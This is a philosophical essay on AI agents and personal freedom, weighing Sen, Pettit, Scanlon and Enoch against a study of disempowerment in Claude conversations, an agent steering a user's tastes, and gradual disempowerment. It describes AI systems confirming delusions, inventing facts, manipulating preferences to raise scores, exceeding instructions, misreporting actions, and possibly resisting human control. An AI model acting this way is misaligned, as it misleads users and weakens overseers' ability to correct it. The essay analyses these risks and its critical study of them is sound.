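Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence outside the laboratory. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, for example when a user repeatedly asked Claude whether her partner was a bad person and accepted its answer.

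Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented facts, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The classifiers also found signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. In some of the latter conversations, people sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

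They found no case in which someone's value judgements had actually been distorted. But their method could detect this only if the person recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely would have no complaint, so the method would miss the cases in which the influence was most effective.

Users' ratings have the same weakness. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of approving ratings than average. So did conversations where people had adopted false beliefs, but those where people had acted against their values got a much lower share. People seem to disapprove when they notice the harm, and it is hard to notice that one's own beliefs are false. A company that trained its models on such ratings might therefore reward the influence it wants to prevent.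 Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score responses in training, and its scores neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

The study had no record of users' earlier values and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much Claude changed anyone. The writing experiments show that AI changed people's opinions, but the assistants did not act on the new opinions. Researchers have found evidence for separate parts of the loop. The complete loop, in which a system changes people because this makes them easier to satisfy, has so far appeared mainly in simulations and mathematical models.

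### Which preferences to follow

If Nora's July preferences are suspect, the agent might follow her January ones. But people have good reasons to change their minds, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to a user's past preferences will fit that user less and less as circumstances change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when it learned his preferences.

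An AI that follows a person's earlier preferences can still change their later ones. The same paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate that life. An assistant that helps him achieve his ambition would therefore change his preferences, and he would wish it had not helped.

Another possible standard is what Nora would want now if she had never had the agent. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but someone has to decide what her life without the agent would have been like. She might have gone on cooking, used a rival agent, or seen more advertisements for takeaways. A comparison group of people without agents can give an estimate, but it becomes less reliable as agents become common, because people without one still eat with friends who have one. The standard also rules out welcome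 influence. People use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they hope it will change them.

A third candidate is what Nora would endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system's influence on a person is acceptable only if, judging by her final preferences, she would not much rather have had some readily available alternative. This test works for the therapy patient, who may be glad of a change he once resisted. But the conspiracy theorist would also endorse his conversion, and Carroll and colleagues warn that judging only by final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. Kanwal and Tran recognise this problem, and also require that people's beliefs stay well grounded and that limits on influence protect them from manipulation. An idealised, fully informed Nora might judge better than the Nora of July, but it is doubtful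 that her verdict would be the actual Nora's own.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a much more cautious rule, under which the system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In the conspiracy case, the system would rightly leave the man alone. But it could not take any action that some possible version of a person would object to, and Kanwal and Tran reasonably complain that a system following this rule would often do nothing.

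None of these standards is good enough for an agent to follow in every case. They are more useful as warnings, and Carroll and colleagues used two of them in much this way in 2022. If Nora's preferences in July differ both from her own in January and from those of similar people who don't use the agent, someone should find out what changed them. They may have changed because she read about salt, or simply because she ate 180 takeaways.

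### The reply that every preference has outside causes

A defender of the agent can say that Nora's preferences were never free of outside influence, since she learned to like cooking from her mother. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. If an outside cause were enough to discredit a preference, there would be no preferences left to follow, and Sen's idea of effective freedom would have no content.

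This is right about causes in general, but some causes are worse than others. One sign of an objectionable change is that it happened because it suited the decider. Nora's mother presumably taught her to cook because she thought cooking worthwhile, though it may also have suited her. A steering agent makes Nora want takeaways because that raises its score, and it would have made her want any other food that scored higher.

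It also matters whether she could assess the change or had agreed to it. She can assess the fact about salt. A smoker who asks an agent to help him lose the taste for cigarettes has agreed in advance, even if the method works without his noticing. But Nora had no chance to assess the loss of her interest in cooking, and she had not agreed to it. If the developers had told her in January that the agent would order takeaways until she lost that interest, she would probably have refused. Her approval in July cannot make up for that, because the same process produced it.

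An earlier refusal does not always settle whether a change in preferences is acceptable. Someone who would have refused to become an opera lover may be taken to a performance, listen carefully, and find that she was wrong. She can say what she hears in the music, and her new taste does not depend on her ignorance of how she got it. Drift is harder to judge because nobody intended the change or offered a reason for it. But if developers learn from a comparison group that their agent puts people off cooking, and keep the design because its match rate is high, they have begun to steer people's preferences.

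Nora's mother also never claimed to decide as Nora would have chosen, but the agent's developers claim that their agent does. That claim justifies the agent's decisions only if Nora's preference can count against them as well as for them. In January, her preference went against the agent's decisions on 30 evenings out of 100. The agent removed most of those objections without answering them, so the developers cannot cite her contentment in July as evidence that it has served her freedom.

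## Freedom that depends on the decider's permission

An agent that left Nora's preferences alone could still stop following them tomorrow, because the company that runs it can change it or switch it off. Today she gets what she prefers, and would get something else if she preferred that. Pettit thinks freedom also requires permission independence, which means that a person's preference must settle the outcome without depending on anyone's continued goodwill.

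### The oil-rich potentate

Pettit imagines a ruler with an enormous oil income who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend it on his very poor subjects. He supplies plenty of food, hires excellent teachers from abroad, subsidises helicopters for public travel, and flies seriously ill people to the best foreign hospitals. He doesn't mind if people decline any of this, so they get what they prefer whether or not they want his help. He will probably stay generous. Pettit says that the subjects have good prospects of being healthy and educated but lack the capability to be so, because the ruler has no obligation to continue.

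In a second version, people can keep their benefits, or gain more, by humouring the ruler, his family and his favourites. Pettit admits that fawning is better than starving, but he expects most readers to find the arrangement repellent. He thinks Cohen overlooked this problem. Cohen held that a person has access to anything she actually has, however she came to have it. On that view, she would have access to a hospital flight even if it depended on the ruler's mood.

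Pettit models his argument for the condition on Berlin's example of a prisoner. If freedom meant only getting what you want, the prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Suppose a master constantly thwarts a servant he dislikes. The servant could learn to like the master, get used to flattering him, or stop minding having to hide what he does. The master would then leave him alone, and the servant would get what he wants. So if the master's goodwill were enough for freedom, the servant could free himself by flattery and deceit.

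But the flatterer gains more than the contented prisoner, who has the same options as before. A servant who charms his master into letting him visit his sister on Sundays can now go or stay, when before he could only stay. It seems natural to say that he is freer on Sundays, though he still isn't free to visit his sister and tell the master what he thinks of him. Pettit's argument therefore shows that flattery doesn't free the servant from his master, but not that it adds nothing to his freedom. The argument also has less force against the ruler who wants no flattery, since his subjects, if they are unfree, must be unfree because of his power alone.

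Pettit thinks a guarantee of good health would not be enough if people could not refuse it, because anyone with the power to stop them opting out could presumably also stop them opting in, and they would have to keep that person happy. Malaria may be an exception. After a successful campaign, residents cannot choose to have the disease, but they don't need the officials' goodwill to stay free of it. An official who turned against them would have to bring the parasite back, whereas the potentate only has to stop paying. Nora's agent is more like the helicopters than the drained pools, because somebody has to keep it running every day.

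### Sen's three cases

Pettit offered all this as a defence of Sen. He thought Sen's theory coincided with his own republican view of freedom, which he traces to ancient Rome. On that view, a slave is unfree because he lives in his master's power, even if the master is kind and never interferes. Pettit calls such power domination.

In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash describes an example that Pettit takes from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The heroine, Nora Helmer (not the Nora with the agent), can do almost anything that the conventions of her time allow. Her husband forbids only macaroons, but he could forbid other things whenever he liked, so Pettit counts her as unfree. Near the end of the play, she tells him that he arranged everything to suit himself. "I came to have the same tastes as yours", she says, or she pretended to. If a person needs someone's permission,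 that someone is also well placed to change what the person wants.

Sen did not accept the defence. He answered Pettit in a 2001 paper, *Reply*, and again in *The Idea of Justice* (Sen 2009), where he agrees that the republican view captures one aspect of freedom but denies that it can replace his own. He compares three situations of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. In the first, nobody helps her. In the second, willing volunteers always help her. In the third, she has well-paid servants who have to obey her. She can go out whenever she wants in both the second and third situations.

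Sen grants that the woman with servants is free in a way that the woman with volunteers is not. But he thinks the difference between being stuck at home and being able to go out matters enormously, and that a republican misses this difference by putting the woman with no help and the woman with volunteers in "the same box of non-freedom". If the republican were right, a supportive society could not make disabled people any freer. Sen gives two more examples. Parents who cannot set up a school themselves depend on politicians to provide one, but a new school still makes their children freer to get an education. The Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that nobody should suffer interference on account of religion. This gave his non-Muslim subjects, who were the majority, effective freedom, although they could not have stopped him if he had decided otherwise.

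In the 2009 version, Sen adds that a social security system might provide the helpers. This makes the case unfair to Pettit, because a legal right to help is not a favour. If the council stops sending a helper, the woman can take it to court, much as she could to enforce a contract with a servant. Qizilbash notes that Pettit himself wants the state to guarantee everyone basic social security and medical care. In *A life of one's own* (2014), De Wispelaere and Casassas use republican freedom to explain what a just society owes its disabled citizens.

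Sen's criticism works better when only volunteers are involved. Suppose a council can either recruit volunteers for 100 people who are stuck at home, or give a legal right to a paid helper to 100 people who already have volunteers. If voluntary help added nothing to freedom, a council that wanted to increase freedom would have to choose the second scheme, but most people would choose the first. Pettit could say that someone with volunteers goes out *freely* without *being* free, since he allows that a person can do something freely by another's favour. But he would then concede most of what Sen wanted, which was to count the outing as a gain in freedom.

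### Self-respect and security

Qizilbash thinks that Sen's approach can capture what is wrong with depending on volunteers without borrowing Pettit's idea of freedom, because self-respect is also a functioning. If the woman cannot respect herself while she relies on other people's kindness, she has the capability for self-respect when servants help her but not when volunteers do. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of the capability approach, lists the social bases of self-respect among her central capabilities.

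This works for people who mind being dependent. But if another woman enjoys the volunteers' company and thinks no less of herself for needing them, Qizilbash's version does not distinguish her from the woman with servants. Pettit would still object that the volunteers can leave her at home whenever they like. In *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), he adds that a person can be in someone's power without knowing it, and may realise only afterwards that she was not fully free. Nussbaum's phrase "the social bases of self-respect" fits such cases better, because those bases can be missing even when a person feels self-respect.

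Begon agrees with Sen that volunteers may make the woman freer, but argues that a government should aim for something more secure. If the volunteers might stop helping, she cannot rely on being able to go out next month, which makes it hard to plan her life. If she has to win their goodwill, they are not treating her as someone entitled to set her own goals. These are good reasons to prefer a legal right over a favour, though security is always a matter of degree, since servants can resign and the money to pay them can run out.

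In a footnote, Begon suggests replacing the servants with machines, in case readers have ethical worries about employing servants. This could also change who is in charge, because Sen's servants have to obey the woman, while a machine is under the control of whoever controls its software. If the manufacturer of a robot helper can disable it remotely, the woman depends on the manufacturer's goodwill instead of the volunteers'.

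### Whether anyone can escape other people's power

If a person is unfree whenever others *could* interfere with her, then perhaps nobody is free. The philosopher Niko Kolodny presses this objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023). The police can protect a woman from her neighbour, but if everyone else in the world joined forces against her, they could stop her from doing anything. They probably never will, but the kindly master may never interfere with his slave either, and Pettit still calls the slave unfree.

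Pettit replies that Kolodny has confused two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* the master to interfere, because he exists and knows he has the power, but it is only possible *that* everyone else will form a group with such a power, since at present they have no common plan and no idea that they could carry one out. But people can acquire this power without a formal agreement. If the customers in a café are hostile racists, and each knows the others would back him up, they already dominate the person who walks in, even if nobody says a word.

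For Pettit, a person in someone's power has a complaint regardless of how likely interference is. Suppose two villages each have a 1% chance of losing their hospital this year, one because the potentate might stop paying for it and the other because a landslide might bury it. The villagers have equal reason to worry about losing treatment, but only those in the first village are in somebody's power. Probability still matters to republicans, and Lovett and Pettit (2019) say in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that institutions should maximize people's chance of escaping domination.

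This seems a good answer to the worry about imaginary gangs. But many real bodies, such as states and employers, could still interfere, so Pettit also asks only that people have enough protection in their basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs, to look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them. Social norms can provide some of this protection. But if norms are enough, a ruler whom custom restrains very reliably might count as harmless, and it is no longer clear why the potentate's reliability should not matter.

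The extra complaint in the hospital example may not be about freedom at all, because the villagers can do the same things with the same probability. *What Is the Point of Nondomination?* argues that the point of protecting people from domination is to give them the civic status of equals. On this view, the potentate's subjects could have plenty of effective freedom and still have good reason to limit his power over them.

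Kolodny also cares about equal standing, but his complaint is about being another person's inferior, and he thinks it makes little sense to rank a person below a company or a state. Pettit counts these bodies as agents that can dominate people. Icardi, in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends Dorothea Gädeke's version of republicanism, in which power must have a lasting social basis to count as domination. On this view, a mugger who catches someone alone in a park, but would run if anybody came, doesn't dominate his victim, because he has power only by luck. A violent man does dominate women if he lives in a society that tolerates violence against them, because he has that power every day. Pettit thinks both men dominate their victims. A technology company's power over its users is more like the violent man's, since it comes from contracts and software and lasts as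 long as they use the product.

### Who can change or withdraw an AI agent

Nora's agent does not belong to her in the way her calendar used to. At least three parties can change what it does.

| Who | What they could do | What Nora could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Replace the model, have it favour certain shops, raise the price or close her account | Complain or move to a rival |
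| A government | Order the provider to withdraw the model or restrict its use | Go to court, or vote if she is a citizen |
| The agent itself | Exceed her instructions or misreport what it did | Disconnect it, if she notices and it cannot prevent her |

The US government has already used this power. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government early access to top AI models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare recounts these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

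For 19 days, people who had relied on the two models had to manage without them, no matter how well the models had served their preferences. Despite its goodwill, Anthropic could not help because it also needed permission.

A republican would object to such an order when officials can use their power more or less as they like. By contrast, a government that withdraws a dangerous product under a clear law, gives its reasons and has to defend them in court is using a power its citizens can check. Users abroad are in a weaker position even when the law is clear, because they have no vote in the country that makes it.

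Losing the agent would mostly be a nuisance for Nora, because she could go back to answering invitations herself. It would be much worse if she had forgotten her passwords, had no other record of her appointments, and belonged to a committee that now sent its invitations only to members' agents.

### Losing the ability to take decisions back

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen to a whole society. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, people can put less pressure on firms and governments by withholding their labour. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, since each replacement may be cheaper or better than what came before, and a firm or country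 that holds back may lose out to its competitors. Those who gain economic power can then use it to influence the law, which makes the change harder to reverse.

People can lose control over a decision while still getting what they want. Suppose a town council lets an AI system draw up its budget, and 90% of residents approve of the result in each of the next ten years. In the first year, twelve officials know how to do the job and could take it back within a month. By the tenth year, only two of them are left, the accounts are in a format that only the system can use, and the neighbouring towns have connected their systems to it. The council still has the legal right to switch the system off, but it is no longer able to because it could not produce a budget without the system.

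By Sen's test, the residents have as much effective freedom as before, but they have lost their virtual control because they can no longer step in if the budget goes wrong. The approval ratings would not show this loss. To detect it in time, the council could once a year have its officials prepare a month's accounts without the system and see how long it takes them.

Pettit's potentate is an extreme case of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. His money comes from oil, so he does not need his subjects' taxes or work, and they have nothing to withhold. But losing economic leverage does not always mean losing political power. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work and still have considerable influence, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Norway's democratic institutions were decades old by then, so it may matter whether people secure their rights before governments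 stop needing their taxes or work. Pensioners also have allies in working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and they would have fewer allies if nobody's work were needed.

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies debated publicly whether people should ever hand over decisions on this scale. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

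Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

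Amodei's distinction is easy to apply to a single ride in a self-driving car. The passenger chooses the destination, can end the ride, and can take the bus tomorrow. But the town council also delegated only a task. People could lose the ability to govern themselves by delegating many such tasks, each as harmless as a car ride. It would be safer to ask at each handover how people would take the decision back, and to ask again after a few years.

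Anthropic's reply concerns what Claude is disposed to do. Philosophers discuss a gentle giant who could interfere with a community whenever he liked but has no wish to. As Icardi explains, republicans generally hold that he still dominates the community, because only his own will restrains him. An AI system that could resist human control but is not disposed to would be in the giant's position. If its developers could reliably set its dispositions, and check that they had succeeded, it would be more like a servant who has to obey. But it would have to obey the developers, so everybody else would depend on them. Training a system to accept oversight is still well worth doing, because a system that could interfere with people but doesn't is much better than one that does.

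### Veto, exit, inspection and loyalty

Users could have several kinds of protection against the people who control their agents. A veto would let Nora stop a decision before it takes effect, and a right of exit would let her leave for another provider. A right of inspection would let her or an independent auditor examine what the agent did and why. A legal duty of loyalty would require the provider to put her instructions before its own profit, just as a trustee may not use a client's money for himself. How these protections work depends heavily on whether, say, the provider makes the agent favour shops that pay commission or a government orders the model off the market.

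| Safeguard | The agent favours shops that pay | A government withdraws the model | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Nora can refuse a purchase, but may not know what the agent left out | No help | Her attention |
| Exit | She can leave once she finds out | Helps if the order does not cover the rival | A rival, and data she can take with her |
| Inspection | She or an auditor can discover the change | May show who gave the order | Access and expertise |
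| Duty of loyalty | She or a regulator can take the provider to court | Little help, because the provider must obey the order | Clear law and affordable courts |

A veto gives Nora content independence for the decisions she sees, but the provider can remove it in its next update. Exit gives her some power over the provider, because a company that expects to lose customers has a reason to treat them well. Kolodny also thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable when people can easily escape them. But exit helps her little if every provider takes commission, or if moving means losing the rules and corrections she has given her agent. Inspection gives her no power by itself, but without it she may never learn that she has a reason to leave or sue.

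A duty of loyalty comes closest to permission independence, because the provider would have to follow Nora's instructions whether or not it wanted to. Republicans have long held that goodwill and self-restraint cannot make people free, and that freedom consists partly in suitable law. But the wording of the law would matter, because a duty to act in Nora's best interests would protect her welfare and might even allow the agent to overrule her. To protect her effective freedom, the law would have to require the agent to do what she would choose, even when the provider thinks she is choosing badly.

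None of these safeguards does much against a government. Users need limits on the government itself, such as a duty to publish its reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Advance notice would also give them time to move their affairs elsewhere.

Nora could avoid much of this by running a model on her own computer, where no provider could switch it off. Such a model would probably be less capable, so she would get what she wanted less often. Sen's comparison of the disabled woman with and without volunteers suggests that we shouldn't dismiss this loss, because help that someone could withdraw may be far better than no help. Nora might reasonably depend on a company to choose her restaurants but not to control her savings.

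## What is lost when a person does not do the choosing

Suppose engineers and lawmakers fix everything that was wrong with Nora's agent. It declines a meeting exactly when she would have declined it, even when she has only just changed her mind. She can overrule it whenever she likes, nobody can take it away from her, and it doesn't change her tastes. Her life then goes as it would if she made every decision, except that she makes very few. In Cohen's terms, the world conforms to her will but she has not brought this about. That matters little when the outcome is freedom from malaria, but Nora's agent also buys birthday presents, writes to her friends and may one day choose where she lives.

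### A gift from a perfect predictor

In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes three reasons for wanting an outcome to depend on one's own choice, and says there may be others. He calls the most obvious one predictive value. For example, he is likely to enjoy a restaurant meal if what he gets depends on how he responds to the menu. The strength of this reason depends on how well he knows the food and how the meal would otherwise be chosen. At an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may enjoy the meal more if one of them orders for him.

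A perfect agent would do what Nora would have done, so she would have no predictive reason to choose for herself. But it would also copy her mistakes. If she would have ordered a curry that was too hot for her, the agent would order it too. Scanlon's friends, by contrast, would get him a meal he enjoys more than the one he would have picked, which is good for his welfare but is not what Sen means by effective freedom.

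Choice can also have demonstrative value, because what someone chooses can express something about them. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, though she would be more likely to get something she liked if she chose it herself. The present he picks reflects how much the occasion matters to him, what he remembers about her tastes, and how imaginative he was in finding something unusual.

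Suppose Nora's agent buys her mother the same green scarf that Nora would have chosen after two hours in the shops. The gift still partly reflects Nora, because the agent followed her taste and her ideas about what her mother likes. But Nora did not spend two hours thinking about her mother. The agent may know that she would have been willing to, and her mother might be pleased to hear it, but most people in her mother's place would prefer that Nora had actually done it.

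Scanlon also wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better. A perfect predictor would take away less here, because it would furnish the room as he would have, rather than to a decorator's taste. He still would not have used his own judgement, and whether he minds that probably depends on how much he enjoys furnishing rooms.

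Finally, choice has symbolic value when people normally decide for themselves unless they are incompetent. Scanlon might order his own food, even if he eats worse, so that his friends don't see how little he knows about food. This value depends heavily on custom. If everybody at the table lets an agent order, nobody looks ignorant. But if a hospital asked all its other patients what they wanted but used a prediction for Nora, she could reasonably feel insulted, even if the prediction was right. As agents become common, letting one decide may become less embarrassing, and a present that someone chose without one may mean more.

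The same considerations can be reasons not to choose. Scanlon might prefer to have no say in whether a friend or a stranger gets a certain job, so that nobody can take the result as his judgment of their merits or as a sign of his loyalty.

### Deep commitments and the last word

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks when it matters that a person *would* have agreed to something. He compares two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion and would both refuse it if awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose refusal is part of a faith she identifies with. The other is afraid of needles and may well wish he weren't. Enoch thinks doctors may give the frightened man the transfusion. He is less sure about the Christian Scientist, because treating her would be an assault on something central to who she is. The value at stake for her is non-alienation,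 or living in line with one's deep commitments.

Enoch illustrates a different value, sovereignty, with a family dinner. His daughter worries about his health and sometimes refuses to pass the salt. He has no deep commitments about salt. But if he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because he should have the last word on what he eats.

A hypothetical choice can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. Doctors who withhold the transfusion treat the Christian Scientist as her commitments require, even though she has decided nothing. But once Enoch has asked for the salt, his daughter gains nothing by pointing out that he would have gone without it if he had read more about blood pressure. Similarly, when John Rawls defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them under fair conditions, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical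 contract is no contract at all. Enoch applies this objection to consent, though he is not sure that it is fair to Rawls.

Some philosophers doubt that hypothetical consent ever matters. If a patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to go on living, her wish to live already seems to justify it, and her hypothetical agreement adds nothing. Enoch answers that when a Christian Scientist would refuse a transfusion, the doctors' reason for withholding it differs from her reason for refusing. They don't share her faith, and they would have the same reason to hold back if her refusal came from some other deep commitment. They respect the fact that she would refuse, whatever her grounds. This is close to Pettit's content independence, and it seems a good answer as long as the doctors would also hold back for a faith they found ridiculous.

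But non-alienation differs slightly from Sen's effective freedom. The man who is afraid of needles would have refused treatment, so by Sen's standard the doctors who treat him go against his freedom, but Enoch sees little alienation in it. The two standards also conflict for a Christian Scientist who would have lost his nerve and asked for the transfusion. Enoch admits he doesn't know what to say about this man when he is unconscious. The same problem would come up every day with Nora's agent. If it does exactly what she would have done, it will answer work emails at midnight, which she does constantly and wishes she didn't.

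It is less clear that the agent violates Nora's sovereignty. Enoch's daughter clearly wrongs him once he has insisted. If Nora's agent ordered salty soup because she would have ordered it, and changed the order as soon as she objected, she would still have the final say. For many small decisions, then, sovereignty seems to require only that she can say no.

Other decisions require the person's actual consent. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you are certain he would have agreed, you can still wrong him by taking it.

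### When deciding is part of what a person wants

The colleague cares about how you get the book as well as whether you get it. Sen's theory allows for such preferences, as his contrast between fasting and starving shows. He later called a result by itself a "culmination outcome", and a result together with the way it came about a "comprehensive outcome". In a 1997 paper, he gives the example of a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair but would not take it herself. She sits in the same chair either way, but the comprehensive outcomes differ and she likes only one of them.

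Many people seem to share Sen's view that results are not all that matters. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as outside observers. An overwhelming majority attached some value to freedom itself.

But once outcomes include who chose, there are some that no other decider can provide. Write (scarf, Nora) for the outcome in which Nora chooses the scarf, and (scarf, agent) for the one in which her agent chooses it. The other possible present is a book. Suppose that she ranks the four outcomes like this, from best to worst:

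1. (scarf, Nora)
2. (book, Nora)
3. (scarf, agent)
4. (book, agent)

The agent can bring about only the third and fourth outcomes. It correctly predicts that she prefers the scarf and buys it, but she likes this outcome less than choosing the worse present herself. Better prediction would not help, because the agent already knows her perfectly. It can give her what she wants only by leaving the decision to her.

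Sen's own theory limits his claim, because a person who would choose to decide for herself can have effective freedom only if she also has control. Sen can easily accept this, since he never denied that control is part of freedom. It is harder to accept for a company that says its agent does exactly what the user would have done, because that would be true only of the culmination outcome, meaning the result apart from how it was reached.

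How often the limit applies depends on what people want. Nora may want to choose her mother's present but not care who picks the wrapping paper. Her agent would also save her two hours, so she might well prefer (scarf, agent) with a free afternoon to (scarf, Nora) without one. The guest at the garden party wants somebody else to decide.

### Promising, forgiving and consenting

Some things cannot happen unless the person does them. Enoch describes consent as the exercise of a normative power, meaning an ability to change what people are permitted or obliged to do. When Nora tells her neighbour that he may use her car, she makes it permissible for him to drive it. Such a power has no effect until the person exercises it, even when it is obvious that they would have.

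Promising works in the same way. Suppose Nora's sister asks her to help move house on Saturday. The agent knows that Nora would promise to come, and replies that she promises. If Nora has never authorised it to make promises, she has not made one, and her sister has only an accurate prediction. Nora could have given the agent this authority in advance, as people give a lawyer power of attorney to sign contracts for them. Its promises would then bind her, but only because she had used a power of her own in authorising it.

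Forgiveness is harder to delegate. Nora's brother apologises for missing her wedding, and her AI agent knows that she will forgive him once she has slept on it. If the agent tells him that evening that she forgives him, the message is false because she is still angry. It may be true by morning, but only because Nora has given up her resentment, which no agent could have done for her.

Enoch's clearest example is sex. If someone has refused, no claim about what they would have agreed to in other circumstances can make sex with them permissible. He thinks sovereignty matters far more here than non-alienation. He allows that there may be exceptions when nobody has refused, such as waking a long-term partner with a touch that would need actual consent elsewhere. Even these exceptions seem to rely on what the couple have already said and done with each other. Predicting the other person's answer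 perfectly would not remove the need to ask, because uncertainty about the answer is not the only reason to ask.

Doctors are permitted to operate on an unconscious patient without her consent because she cannot give it. What she would have chosen helps them decide what to do, but it does not substitute for her consent, so the case is not a counterexample.

### What people learn by choosing

Nora's improved agent does not change her preferences, but it does not give her practice at choosing either. When she bought presents for her mother, she noticed what her mother picked up in shops and put back. If she stops buying them, she will probably notice less, and the agent will run out of observations.

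She may also lose a way of finding out about herself. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can tell an AI what they want. Their 267 American participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI to make similar choices for them. The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the choices and another the instructions. On average, the first copy correctly predicted 74% of each person's later decisions and the second 71%, and two past choices were as useful as the full written instructions.

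The participants could look back at their choices while they wrote, but they still could not describe their preferences fully. A full description was possible, since instructions that an AI wrote worked about as well as the choices did. People's choices apparently contain information about them that they have not put into words. Someone who seldom chooses produces less of this information, and is less likely to make a choice that surprises her and realise from it that she has changed.

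A defender of the agent could reply that it knows Nora better than she does and could tell her about herself. This might be very useful, and people already learn about themselves from friends. But if she can settle a hard choice only by committing to one of the options, the agent has nothing to tell her about it. On other choices, she would have to take the agent's word, and she would struggle to notice if it was wrong.

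Choosing may also affect how people carry out a decision. *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating* found that letting people choose their work arrangements made them more productive, beyond the benefit of getting arrangements that suited them. If this holds more widely, an employer who perfectly predicted and assigned the task each worker would pick would get less work from them than one who let them pick.

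### What people pay to decide

Economists have tried to measure how much people value deciding, apart from any better result it brings. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment in which one participant, the principal, could keep a decision or leave it to another, the agent. Whoever decided chose between two projects. One usually paid the principal more, and the other paid the agent more. The decider also paid for effort, a number from 0 to 100 that set the project's percentage chance of success. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him decide. At that level, she should have found keeping the decision and giving it away equally attractive.

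Later the researchers turned her answers into two lotteries, without telling her where they came from. One lottery had the same prizes and probabilities as keeping the decision, and the other had the same ones as giving it away at her minimum. They asked her for the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each. Suppose she said 140 points for the first and 160 for the second. She had treated the two as equal when a decision was at stake, so keeping the decision must have been worth 20 points to her.

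Swiss participants valued the decision at 27 points on average, according to Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, who repeated the experiment in France and Japan. They analysed 274 principals and varied who would decide if the principal did not. Sometimes it was another person, and sometimes a computer program that always picked the project that was better for its own side and chose its effort at random. These are the average values of keeping the decision, in points:

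| Who would decide otherwise | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A program, with no other person affected | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| A program acting for another person | 42.4 | 31.4 |

In France, 36.5 points were worth about €0.91. The participants were willing to give up money to make a decision themselves even when a program would otherwise have made it, though a program cannot dominate anyone or look down on them. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux concluded that people wanted to carry out their own decisions, and found no clear sign that they wanted power over others or independence from them.

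Neri and Rommeswinkel reached a different conclusion in *Decision Rights* (2014, revised in 2018). One participant in each pair bid in an auction for the right to make a choice that affected them both. The researchers varied how much the right let bidders determine their own payoff, determine the other person's, or stop the other person from determining the bidder's. They also measured bidders' attitudes to risk, since a cautious person might bid high to avoid uncertainty. Bidders valued the right at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs, beyond what it added to their expected earnings. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of between 56% and 77% of participants, depending on the analysis, and the researchers found only weak evidence that people valued the freedom to choose.

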